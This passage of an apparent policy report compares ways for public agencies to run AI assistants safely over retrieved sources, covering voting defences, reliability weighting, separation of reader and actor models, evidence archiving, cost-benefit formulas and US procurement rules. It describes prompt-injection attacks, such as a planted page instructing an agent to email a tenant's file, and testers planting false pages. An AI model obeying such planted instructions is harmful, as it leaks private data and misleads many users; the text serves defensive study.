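Here the new figure leads by 6 − 1 = 5 votes, which is more than the two planted pages can overcome. Just after the limit changed, though, the honest pages might have split four to three, a lead of only one. Two planted pages could then make the old figure win five votes to four just by repeating it.

Voting fails when most pages are false. If six of ten pages are planted, the correct answer gets at most four votes. Voting also fails when pages copy one another. If three pages report the correct figure from independent checks and seven reprint one mistaken article, the wrong figure wins by seven votes to three. Counting the copies as one source would make the correct figure win by three to one, but RobustRAG counts each page separately. In a data void, nine pages may contain nothing relevant, and then the single planted page wins by one vote to none. An agency should therefore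 require a minimum number of independent sources before the assistant answers.

Most answers can't be counted directly as votes, because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "£204 a week" and "the limit is now £204". One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts key words from each answer, keeps those that enough answers share, and has the model write a reply from them. By the paper's default for short answers, a word must appear in at least 20% of the answers that aren't abstentions, or in three answers if that is fewer. The example has nine such answers, so the threshold is 1.8. The £196 figure drops out, but £240 appears twice and stays in, so the model has to choose between a true figure and a planted one. A minimum of three would remove £240, but also any correct detail that appeared on only two pages. The default does handle a single planted page, which is what the paper's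 main tests used.

In one of those tests, Xiang and colleagues asked a Mistral model 100 questions about recent news. When they planted an injection in one of ten passages, ordinary retrieval fell from 69% correct to 5%. The key-word version scored 71% without the attack and 72% with it. For 38% of the questions, they could also prove that nothing an attacker wrote in a single passage would make the answer wrong. This guarantee disappeared when half the passages were planted. Answers took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long. Longer texts also got worse, with the quality score for short biographies falling from 78 to 65 out of 100 even without an attack.

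### Giving more weight to reliable sources

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) combines the answers differently. After the model has answered from each page, a smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. Software then looks for the largest set of pages whose answers don't conflict. In the example, that is the six pages that give £204. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked pages. The main model then reads the chosen pages in full, so it keeps details that a list of key words would lose.

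The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on news questions, with ten documents and at most one planted injection.

| Method | No attack | Planted page ranked first | Planted page ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RobustRAG (key words) | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no accuracy in normal use. On biographies it scored 80 out of 100 without an attack, compared with 61 for RobustRAG. With a Mistral model and ten documents, the typical time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds. The system makes eleven calls to the main model instead of one, although ten of them include only one page each.

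The mathematical guarantee is limited. It assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are planted, and even then the chance of choosing a planted document becomes small only as the number of documents grows. It also assumes that honest pages rarely contradict each other, which isn't true in the weeks after a rule changes. In the default test of *PRA-RAG* (2026), a later defence that combines small groups of passages, planted texts are also a minority, at one in eight.

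For larger searches, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 random samples of two documents each, favouring higher-ranked documents. Each document has 0.9 times the weight of the one above it, so the first of 50 is about 175 times as likely to be drawn as the last. In tests with Mistral, a planted page reached the final selection for fewer than 1% of questions when ranked 50th and for 61% when ranked first. Weighting therefore protects well against planted pages that rank low, but poorly against an attacker who can get a page to the top of the results. An agency could instead set its own weights, giving an official register more than a blog regardless of search rank.

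Neither method suits every question. Nine pages may state a general rule while the tenth has the exception that decides a person's case. A vote would discard the exception, and the contradiction check might remove the page that contains it. Tax specialists found this kind of omission in GOV.UK Chat. Questions that require facts from several pages are also a problem, because no single page can answer them. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their system would favour the view of the highest-ranked sources on political disputes. Voting works best for a question with one short answer that several independent pages are likely to give.

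### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Voting doesn't control what an assistant does after it has read a page. If the assistant can open files or send messages, an agency can divide the work between two models, an arrangement Willison proposed in 2023. One model reads untrusted pages without access to private data or tools, while the other has that access but never sees the pages.

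Suppose a council's assistant has to check a heating engineer's website before booking a repair. The actor asks whether the engineer is registered and when the registration expires. The reader opens the page and returns "yes" and "31 March 2027". Ordinary software checks that the first value is a yes or a no and the second is a real date, then passes them to the actor. If the page also contains an instruction to email the tenant's file to a stranger, the reader may try to follow it, but it has no access to the file or to email. It can't pass the instruction to the actor either, because the software accepts only a yes or no and a date.

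Designs differ in how much the actor may learn. In Willison's original version, it receives only a label, such as "summary 1", which software later replaces with the actual text for the user. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL, in which the trusted model writes the steps as a program and a separate model processes the untrusted data. *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that a plan made in advance can't take account of facts that emerge only during the work.

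In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the reader return numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. They built an ordinary and a separated version of each of three agents.

| Task | Success, ordinary | Success, separated | Attacks that worked, ordinary | Attacks that worked, separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
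| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Arranging meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The method works well for scheduling meetings because a proposed time is easy to choose from a list. It doesn't work well for bug reports, because the clue is often in the plain-language description. The reader could pass on the type of bug and the likely lines of code, but not that description. In a benefits office, the method would probably work better for checking a date on a form than for understanding why a claimant missed an appointment.

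*L3M* (2026) gives a way to measure how much a page can influence the actor through the reader. If the reader must choose one of three words, the page can pass at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information to the actor in each call, or about 16 bits over ten calls. These limits hold only if the timing and failures of the calls reveal nothing more and the actor never opens the page itself.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that click through websites. Its software hides reviews, comments and other material that the site's owner can't vouch for, and the agent has to ask a reader about anything it needs from that material. None of the injection attacks in the paper's tests worked. On the ten test websites, the typical cost per task was between 1.05 and 1.84 times that of an unprotected agent,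 depending on the model and the task. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, probably because the agent had less to look through.

That guarantee depends on an honest site owner and correct labels. When a model labelled the untrusted parts of three real sites, it missed none on Reddit, about 6% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab, a site for software projects. Some tasks also needed free text, such as explaining what feature a user had requested, so the researchers let the reader return text if a person approved it first. An assistant that only explains web pages would need that approval constantly, so separation works better for actions that depend on a few facts.

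The reader can still return a false value. A page may wrongly list an engineer as registered, and the reader's "yes" will pass every check. For facts like this, the council should query the official register. Where no register exists, the reader can examine several pages in separate calls and the software can take a vote, which is simple because the possible answers are fixed in advance. In a similar design by Jacob and colleagues, the reader scored each product review from 0 to 10 and the shopping agent saw only the median, so a single planted review could change little.

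### Keeping a copy of the evidence

All these designs base the agency's answers on pages that may later change. In the Icelandic study, six of the 77 written comments on flagged web sources complained of broken links, although the review lasted only about eight weeks. Lost evidence also made it harder to trace how West Midlands Police, using Copilot, came up with a football match that never took place.

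The software should save the text the model received at the time it received it. A later copy isn't good enough, because the page may have changed and some sites show AI systems different text from what people see. The record should also contain the address after any redirects, the time, the query, the passages the model used, the model version and the answer. A screenshot of the page helps an auditor see whether any text was hidden from human readers.

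The software can show that nobody has altered a copy by calculating a hash, a short string of characters that changes if even one letter of the file does. The agency should store the hash with another body, such as its auditor, because someone who could change both the file and the hash could hide the alteration. A matching hash proves that the copy is unchanged, but not that the original page was accurate.

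Storage is unlikely to prevent an agency from saving the pages its answers cite. The reviewed Icelandic web answers cited 5.8 sources on average. If each saved page took up 100 kilobytes, a million answers would need about 580 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Pictures would add to this, though the software could save space by storing identical copies only once. Protecting privacy is harder, because the questions may describe someone's illness or debts. The agency can store the pages separately from the questions, restrict who may link them, and delete the questions once the time limit for appeals has passed.

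Einarsson and colleagues point out that public services routinely log questions and answers but seldom record whether the sources would pass expert review. If an agency saves the pages behind each answer, an expert can check a random sample every month. If a page turns out to be false, staff can search the archive for every other answer that relied on it and contact the people who received them, provided the service knows who they are.

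## How can an agency compare the designs for one task?

None of these designs suits every task, so an agency should start by describing one task narrowly. "Benefits advice" is too broad because it covers both showing a carer where to find the claim form and telling them whether they qualify, which is much riskier. A useful description includes the kind of question, who asks it and what they will do with the answer.

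### Six things to establish

| Question about the task | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What private data can the system read? | Live web search could leak it |
| Does the user need every relevant item? | A system that reads only the best few passages will miss some |
| How fast do the facts change? | A stored copy loses accuracy at that speed |
| Who would gain by planting material? | One planted page can give many people the same wrong answer |
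| Can anyone undo an error? | This largely sets the cost of a wrong answer |
| Can a person take over if the system abstains? | This sets the cost of no answer |

The first question is whether a design protects private data, because one that could send a witness's address to a stranger isn't worth testing for accuracy. The second is whether the task requires complete results, because a search for every relevant law needs a different tool and a different measure of success. If a design is still suitable after both questions, the agency can use the other four to estimate the value of its answers.

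### The expected value of each design

Let a right answer be worth 1, a wrong answer cost c and a missing answer cost a. If a design gives R right answers, W wrong answers and N missing ones per 100 questions, its value is:

R − cW − aN

The Icelandic test provides figures for R, W and N. In the closed mode, evaluators judged that the answer addressed the question in 48.5% of evaluations and was accurate in 89% of those, which gives about 43 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 evaluations. For web search, the rates were 91.5% and 85%, which give about 78 right and 14 wrong.

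The table adds two versions of a design that searches the closed collection first and the web second. The ideal version goes to the web exactly when the closed answer has failed. The other goes to the web whenever the closed answer contains the stock sentence about insufficient material. The last three columns give each design's value when a missing answer carries no penalty, calculated from unrounded figures.

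| Design | Right | Wrong | No answer | Value if c = 2 | Value if c = 5 | Value if c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed collection | 43 | 5 | 52 | 32 | 16 | −10 |
| Open web search | 78 | 14 | 8 | 50 | 9 | −59 |
| Closed first, ideal | 83 | 12 | 4 | 58 | 21 | −41 |
| Closed first, stock sentence | 75 | 12 | 13 | 51 | 14 | −47 |

Web search gives about 35 more right answers than the closed design and about 8 more wrong ones. The closed design is therefore better only if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about four times the benefit of a right one (34.6 / 8.4 ≈ 4.1).

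There is also an upper limit. If a share p of a system's answers is right, answering is better than staying silent only when:

c < p / (1 − p)

The limit is about 8 for the closed design and 5.7 for web search. If an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, every design in the table does net harm, and the agency shouldn't launch any of them for that task.

The ideal closed-first design beats the closed collection alone until c reaches 5.7, because the extra answers all come from the web. The version that relies on the stock sentence does worse because that sentence does not reliably indicate failure. An agency would gain more from detecting failed answers reliably than from most changes to the search.

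### What could change the result

These figures illustrate the calculation, and an agency should replace them with its own. The accuracy rates come from a subset that Einarsson and colleagues treat as exploratory, and the gap between 89% and 85% could be due to chance. If both rates were 87%, the closed design would overtake web search only at c = 6.7, the point at which both become harmful, so its advantage in this example depends on the four-point gap.

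The closed-first rows also assume that the web does as well on the questions sent to it as on questions in general. The matched questions support this assumption for how often the web answers. Web search answered 82 questions that the closed mode missed. If it answered 91.5% of all 179, the closed mode missed about 89, and the web answered about 92% of those. Nobody measured how accurate those 82 answers were. If the web's accuracy on such questions were 80%, the ideal version of closed-first would give about 81 right answers and 15 wrong ones, hardly different from web search alone.

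The calculation treats every miss as harmless, but most web answers that missed the question lacked the stock sentence saying so. If such answers from either design count as wrong, web search gives 22 wrong answers and the closed design gives 12, and the closed design is better when c is above 3.4.

The cost of abstention matters more. The closed design now beats web search when:

c > 4.1 + 5.1a

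If getting no answer harms someone as much as a right answer would help them (a = 1), the threshold rises to just over nine. If the assistant passes the question to a helpline, and this referral is worth half as much as an immediate right answer (a = −0.5), the threshold falls to about 1.6. Staffing the helpline can therefore improve a closed design more than adding articles would.

Now suppose an attacker plants a page that makes every web answer about one grant wrong, and 5% of questions are about that grant. Web search then gives about 74 right answers and 18 wrong ones per 100, and the closed design does better when c is above 2.4. These averages don't show that the added errors all concern the same grant. In a service with 10,000 questions a month, 500 people would receive the same false answer, perhaps with a link to the same fraudster. A stale page in a closed collection can also mislead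 everyone who asks about it, but the agency can correct that page itself.

### Benefits advice

For a public assistant that answers general questions about benefits, the comparison favours a closed collection with stored copies of neighbouring governments' guidance. The agency can leave case files out of the system, and staff can schedule updates around known changes in benefit rates. Claims-handling firms and fraudsters would gain from planting pages on the open web. When the assistant abstains, a helpline can take over.

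GOV.UK Chat leaves about 12 of every 100 in-scope questions unanswered. Sending those 12 to the open web would add about 9 right answers and 2 wrong ones, assuming the Icelandic rates. That tradeoff is reasonable for questions about opening hours but poor for questions about eligibility, where a wrong "no" could cost someone months of payments.

At the tool's reported accuracy of 90%, answering is worthwhile only if the harm from an error is less than nine times the benefit of a right answer. "What is the earnings limit?" probably meets that test, since a claimant can check the figure on the linked page, but "Do I qualify?" may not. For that second question, the assistant could give the rule and its main exceptions and leave the decision to an official. The agency should judge the helpline by the same standard, because people also make mistakes, as the Canadian telephone audit showed.

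### A survey of statutes

A department that wants to find every law requiring it to report to parliament needs completeness above all, because a reader can't tell from the answer that a statute is missing. Few people would gain by planting material, and nobody outside the legislature can easily change the official text. The best starting point is a closed copy of the whole legal code and a system like STARA, which examines every candidate provision instead of picking the few best matches.

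This task produces one long list rather than a hundred separate answers, so the value formula doesn't fit it. The department has to estimate how many relevant provisions the list leaves out, and a separate web search can help. Suppose the closed search finds 120 relevant provisions and the web search finds 60, 48 of them already on the closed list. The closed search found 80% of what the web search found (48 / 60). If those 60 are a fair sample of all the relevant provisions, there are about 150 in total (120 / 0.8). The two searches together found 132, so about 18 are still missing.

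That estimate is probably too low, because both searches are likely to miss the same oddly worded provisions. Lawyers can improve it by reading a few randomly chosen chapters in full. They should also check the regulations.

### A threat assessment

Suppose an intelligence officer asks whether a building is still in military use. The answer may stay the same for ten years and then change in a month. An enemy would gain by planting material, the question is secret, and nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building.

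If a wrong answer does 1,000 times as much harm as a right one does good, an assistant must be right more than 99.9% of the time for answering to be better than not answering. No test described so far comes close to showing that level of accuracy. The assistant should therefore find evidence, show how old it is and point out conflicts, and leave the judgement to analysts.

Secrecy rules out live web search in the same conversation. An isolated network with regular copies of maps, satellite images and public registers is the natural choice, but it doesn't make the records accurate, as the Minab strike showed. The agency still has to block expired records and give analysts time to check records. Abstaining does little harm only if commanders are willing to wait.

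### How to run a fair trial

A trial should use real questions, such as a random sample from the helpline with personal details removed. The agency can add questions of the kinds where errors do the most harm and report those results separately. Both designs should answer every question on the same day. Each should answer every question several times, because New York's chatbot gave different answers to identical questions.

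If both designs answer the same questions, neither gets an easier set. The comparison then depends on the questions where only one design succeeds. Iceland's split of 82 to 8 on those questions is too uneven to attribute to chance. A split of 14 to 6 would be much weaker evidence, because two equally good designs would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

Reviewers should score answers and sources separately. In Iceland, the citations revealed the design, so an agency could give one group of reviewers the answers without links and ask another to judge the sources. The second group should be able to flag any source as outdated, one-sided, irrelevant or untrustworthy, whichever design cited it. Einarsson and colleagues also recommend scoring the balance of the whole answer, since an answer can give only one side of a dispute even when each source is acceptable. Two people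 should score a planned share of the answers so that the agency knows how often reviewers disagree.

Ordinary questions may never expose the worst faults, so testers have to plant bad material in the sources. They can put last year's benefit rates into a copy of the closed collection, and false pages and hidden instructions into a copy of the web results. For each planted item, they should record whether the system retrieved it, whether the answer used it and whether the user got a warning. The planted material should stay off the public web, where a real claimant or another assistant might find it.

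Rare errors require large samples. If a system makes a serious error with probability p, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent trials is:

(1 − p)^300

A system that makes a serious error in 1% of its answers still has about a 5% chance of answering 300 test questions without one. A perfect score on 300 questions therefore doesn't rule out 1,000 serious errors a month in a service that answers 100,000 questions a month. To rule out an error rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, the agency needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, and rewordings of one question don't count as separate trials. At the roughly €10 per answer that the Icelandic reviewers earned, scoring 3,000 questions in both designs would cost about €60,000. An agency with less money could concentrate on the most dangerous questions and keep sampling answers after launch.

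### What American buying rules require

The main US federal rules cover testing, disclosure and monitoring, and largely let each agency choose between a closed collection and the web. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wrote most of them. Its *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires agencies to test products before awarding a contract, as far as practicable. Contracts must let agencies re-evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter. An agency that runs its own evaluation must use its own test data, which should resemble real use and be inaccessible to the vendor. The memo also encourages agencies to make vendors return to the previous version if a new one performs worse.

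Agencies told GAO, Congress's audit office, that they have difficulty with early testing and continuous evaluation of AI. Officials said they buy AI as a continuing service, so the product can change after they test it.

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things like people's rights, safety or access to government programmes. Agencies must test such a system before launch and write an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews. They must also monitor the system after launch, train its operators and offer timely human review and appeal where appropriate. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. Small pilots can be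 exempt.

A benefits chatbot could fall outside this definition. The rules clearly apply when an official relies on it to refuse a claim. But if a carer never applies because of a wrong answer from the chatbot, the agency might argue that it made no decision, although the carer loses the same money as after a refusal. An agency would do well to apply the stricter rules in both cases.

OMB's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) comes closest to addressing the question of sources. Agencies buying a language model must request the model's acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask how the model's instructions deal with incomplete or contradictory information, and whether the product can cite its sources. These optional requests are the most useful for comparing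 retrieval designs. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves, so an agency has good reason to run its own trial. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

A newer contract clause from the General Services Administration, mandatory since 19 October 2026, gives agencies more power after they buy. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government can run its own automated assessments and suspend a model at any time. Vendors have seven days to report a material change that makes outputs less truthful or otherwise degrades performance. But a change in search ranking can alter an assistant's sources without the vendor noticing a loss of quality, as the unexplained shift in the Icelandic citations suggests. An agency should therefore also ask for notice of every change to the search service.

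The clause also lets the government check for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that this phrase could mean different things to different people. An official could use such a vague test to push an assistant's answers towards the government's own views, so the agency should publish the criteria it applies.

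If the vendor supplies the closed collection, the agency should check who owns it. The law firm Wiley explains in its alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that a knowledge base the vendor built before or independently of the contract counts as the vendor's "Background Data". An agency that wants to inspect that collection, see what changes or keep a copy for appeals should write those rights into the contract.

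Other governments publish material that buyers can use. Britain's public record for GOV.UK Chat is a good model for what to request from a supplier. The five-country security guidance on AI agents is a reason not to give the same agent access to both case files and web search.

The OMB rules are weakest for the threat assessment. The memo on high-impact AI excludes national security systems, which other policies govern, and its minimum practices don't bind intelligence agencies, though OMB encourages them to comply. The memo on unbiased AI also exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. On 20 October 2026 the Pentagon issued templates for applying that memo to its own purchases (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Buyers can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. For a threat-assessment tool, they could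 require the vendor to show what the model does when two reports about the same building disagree.
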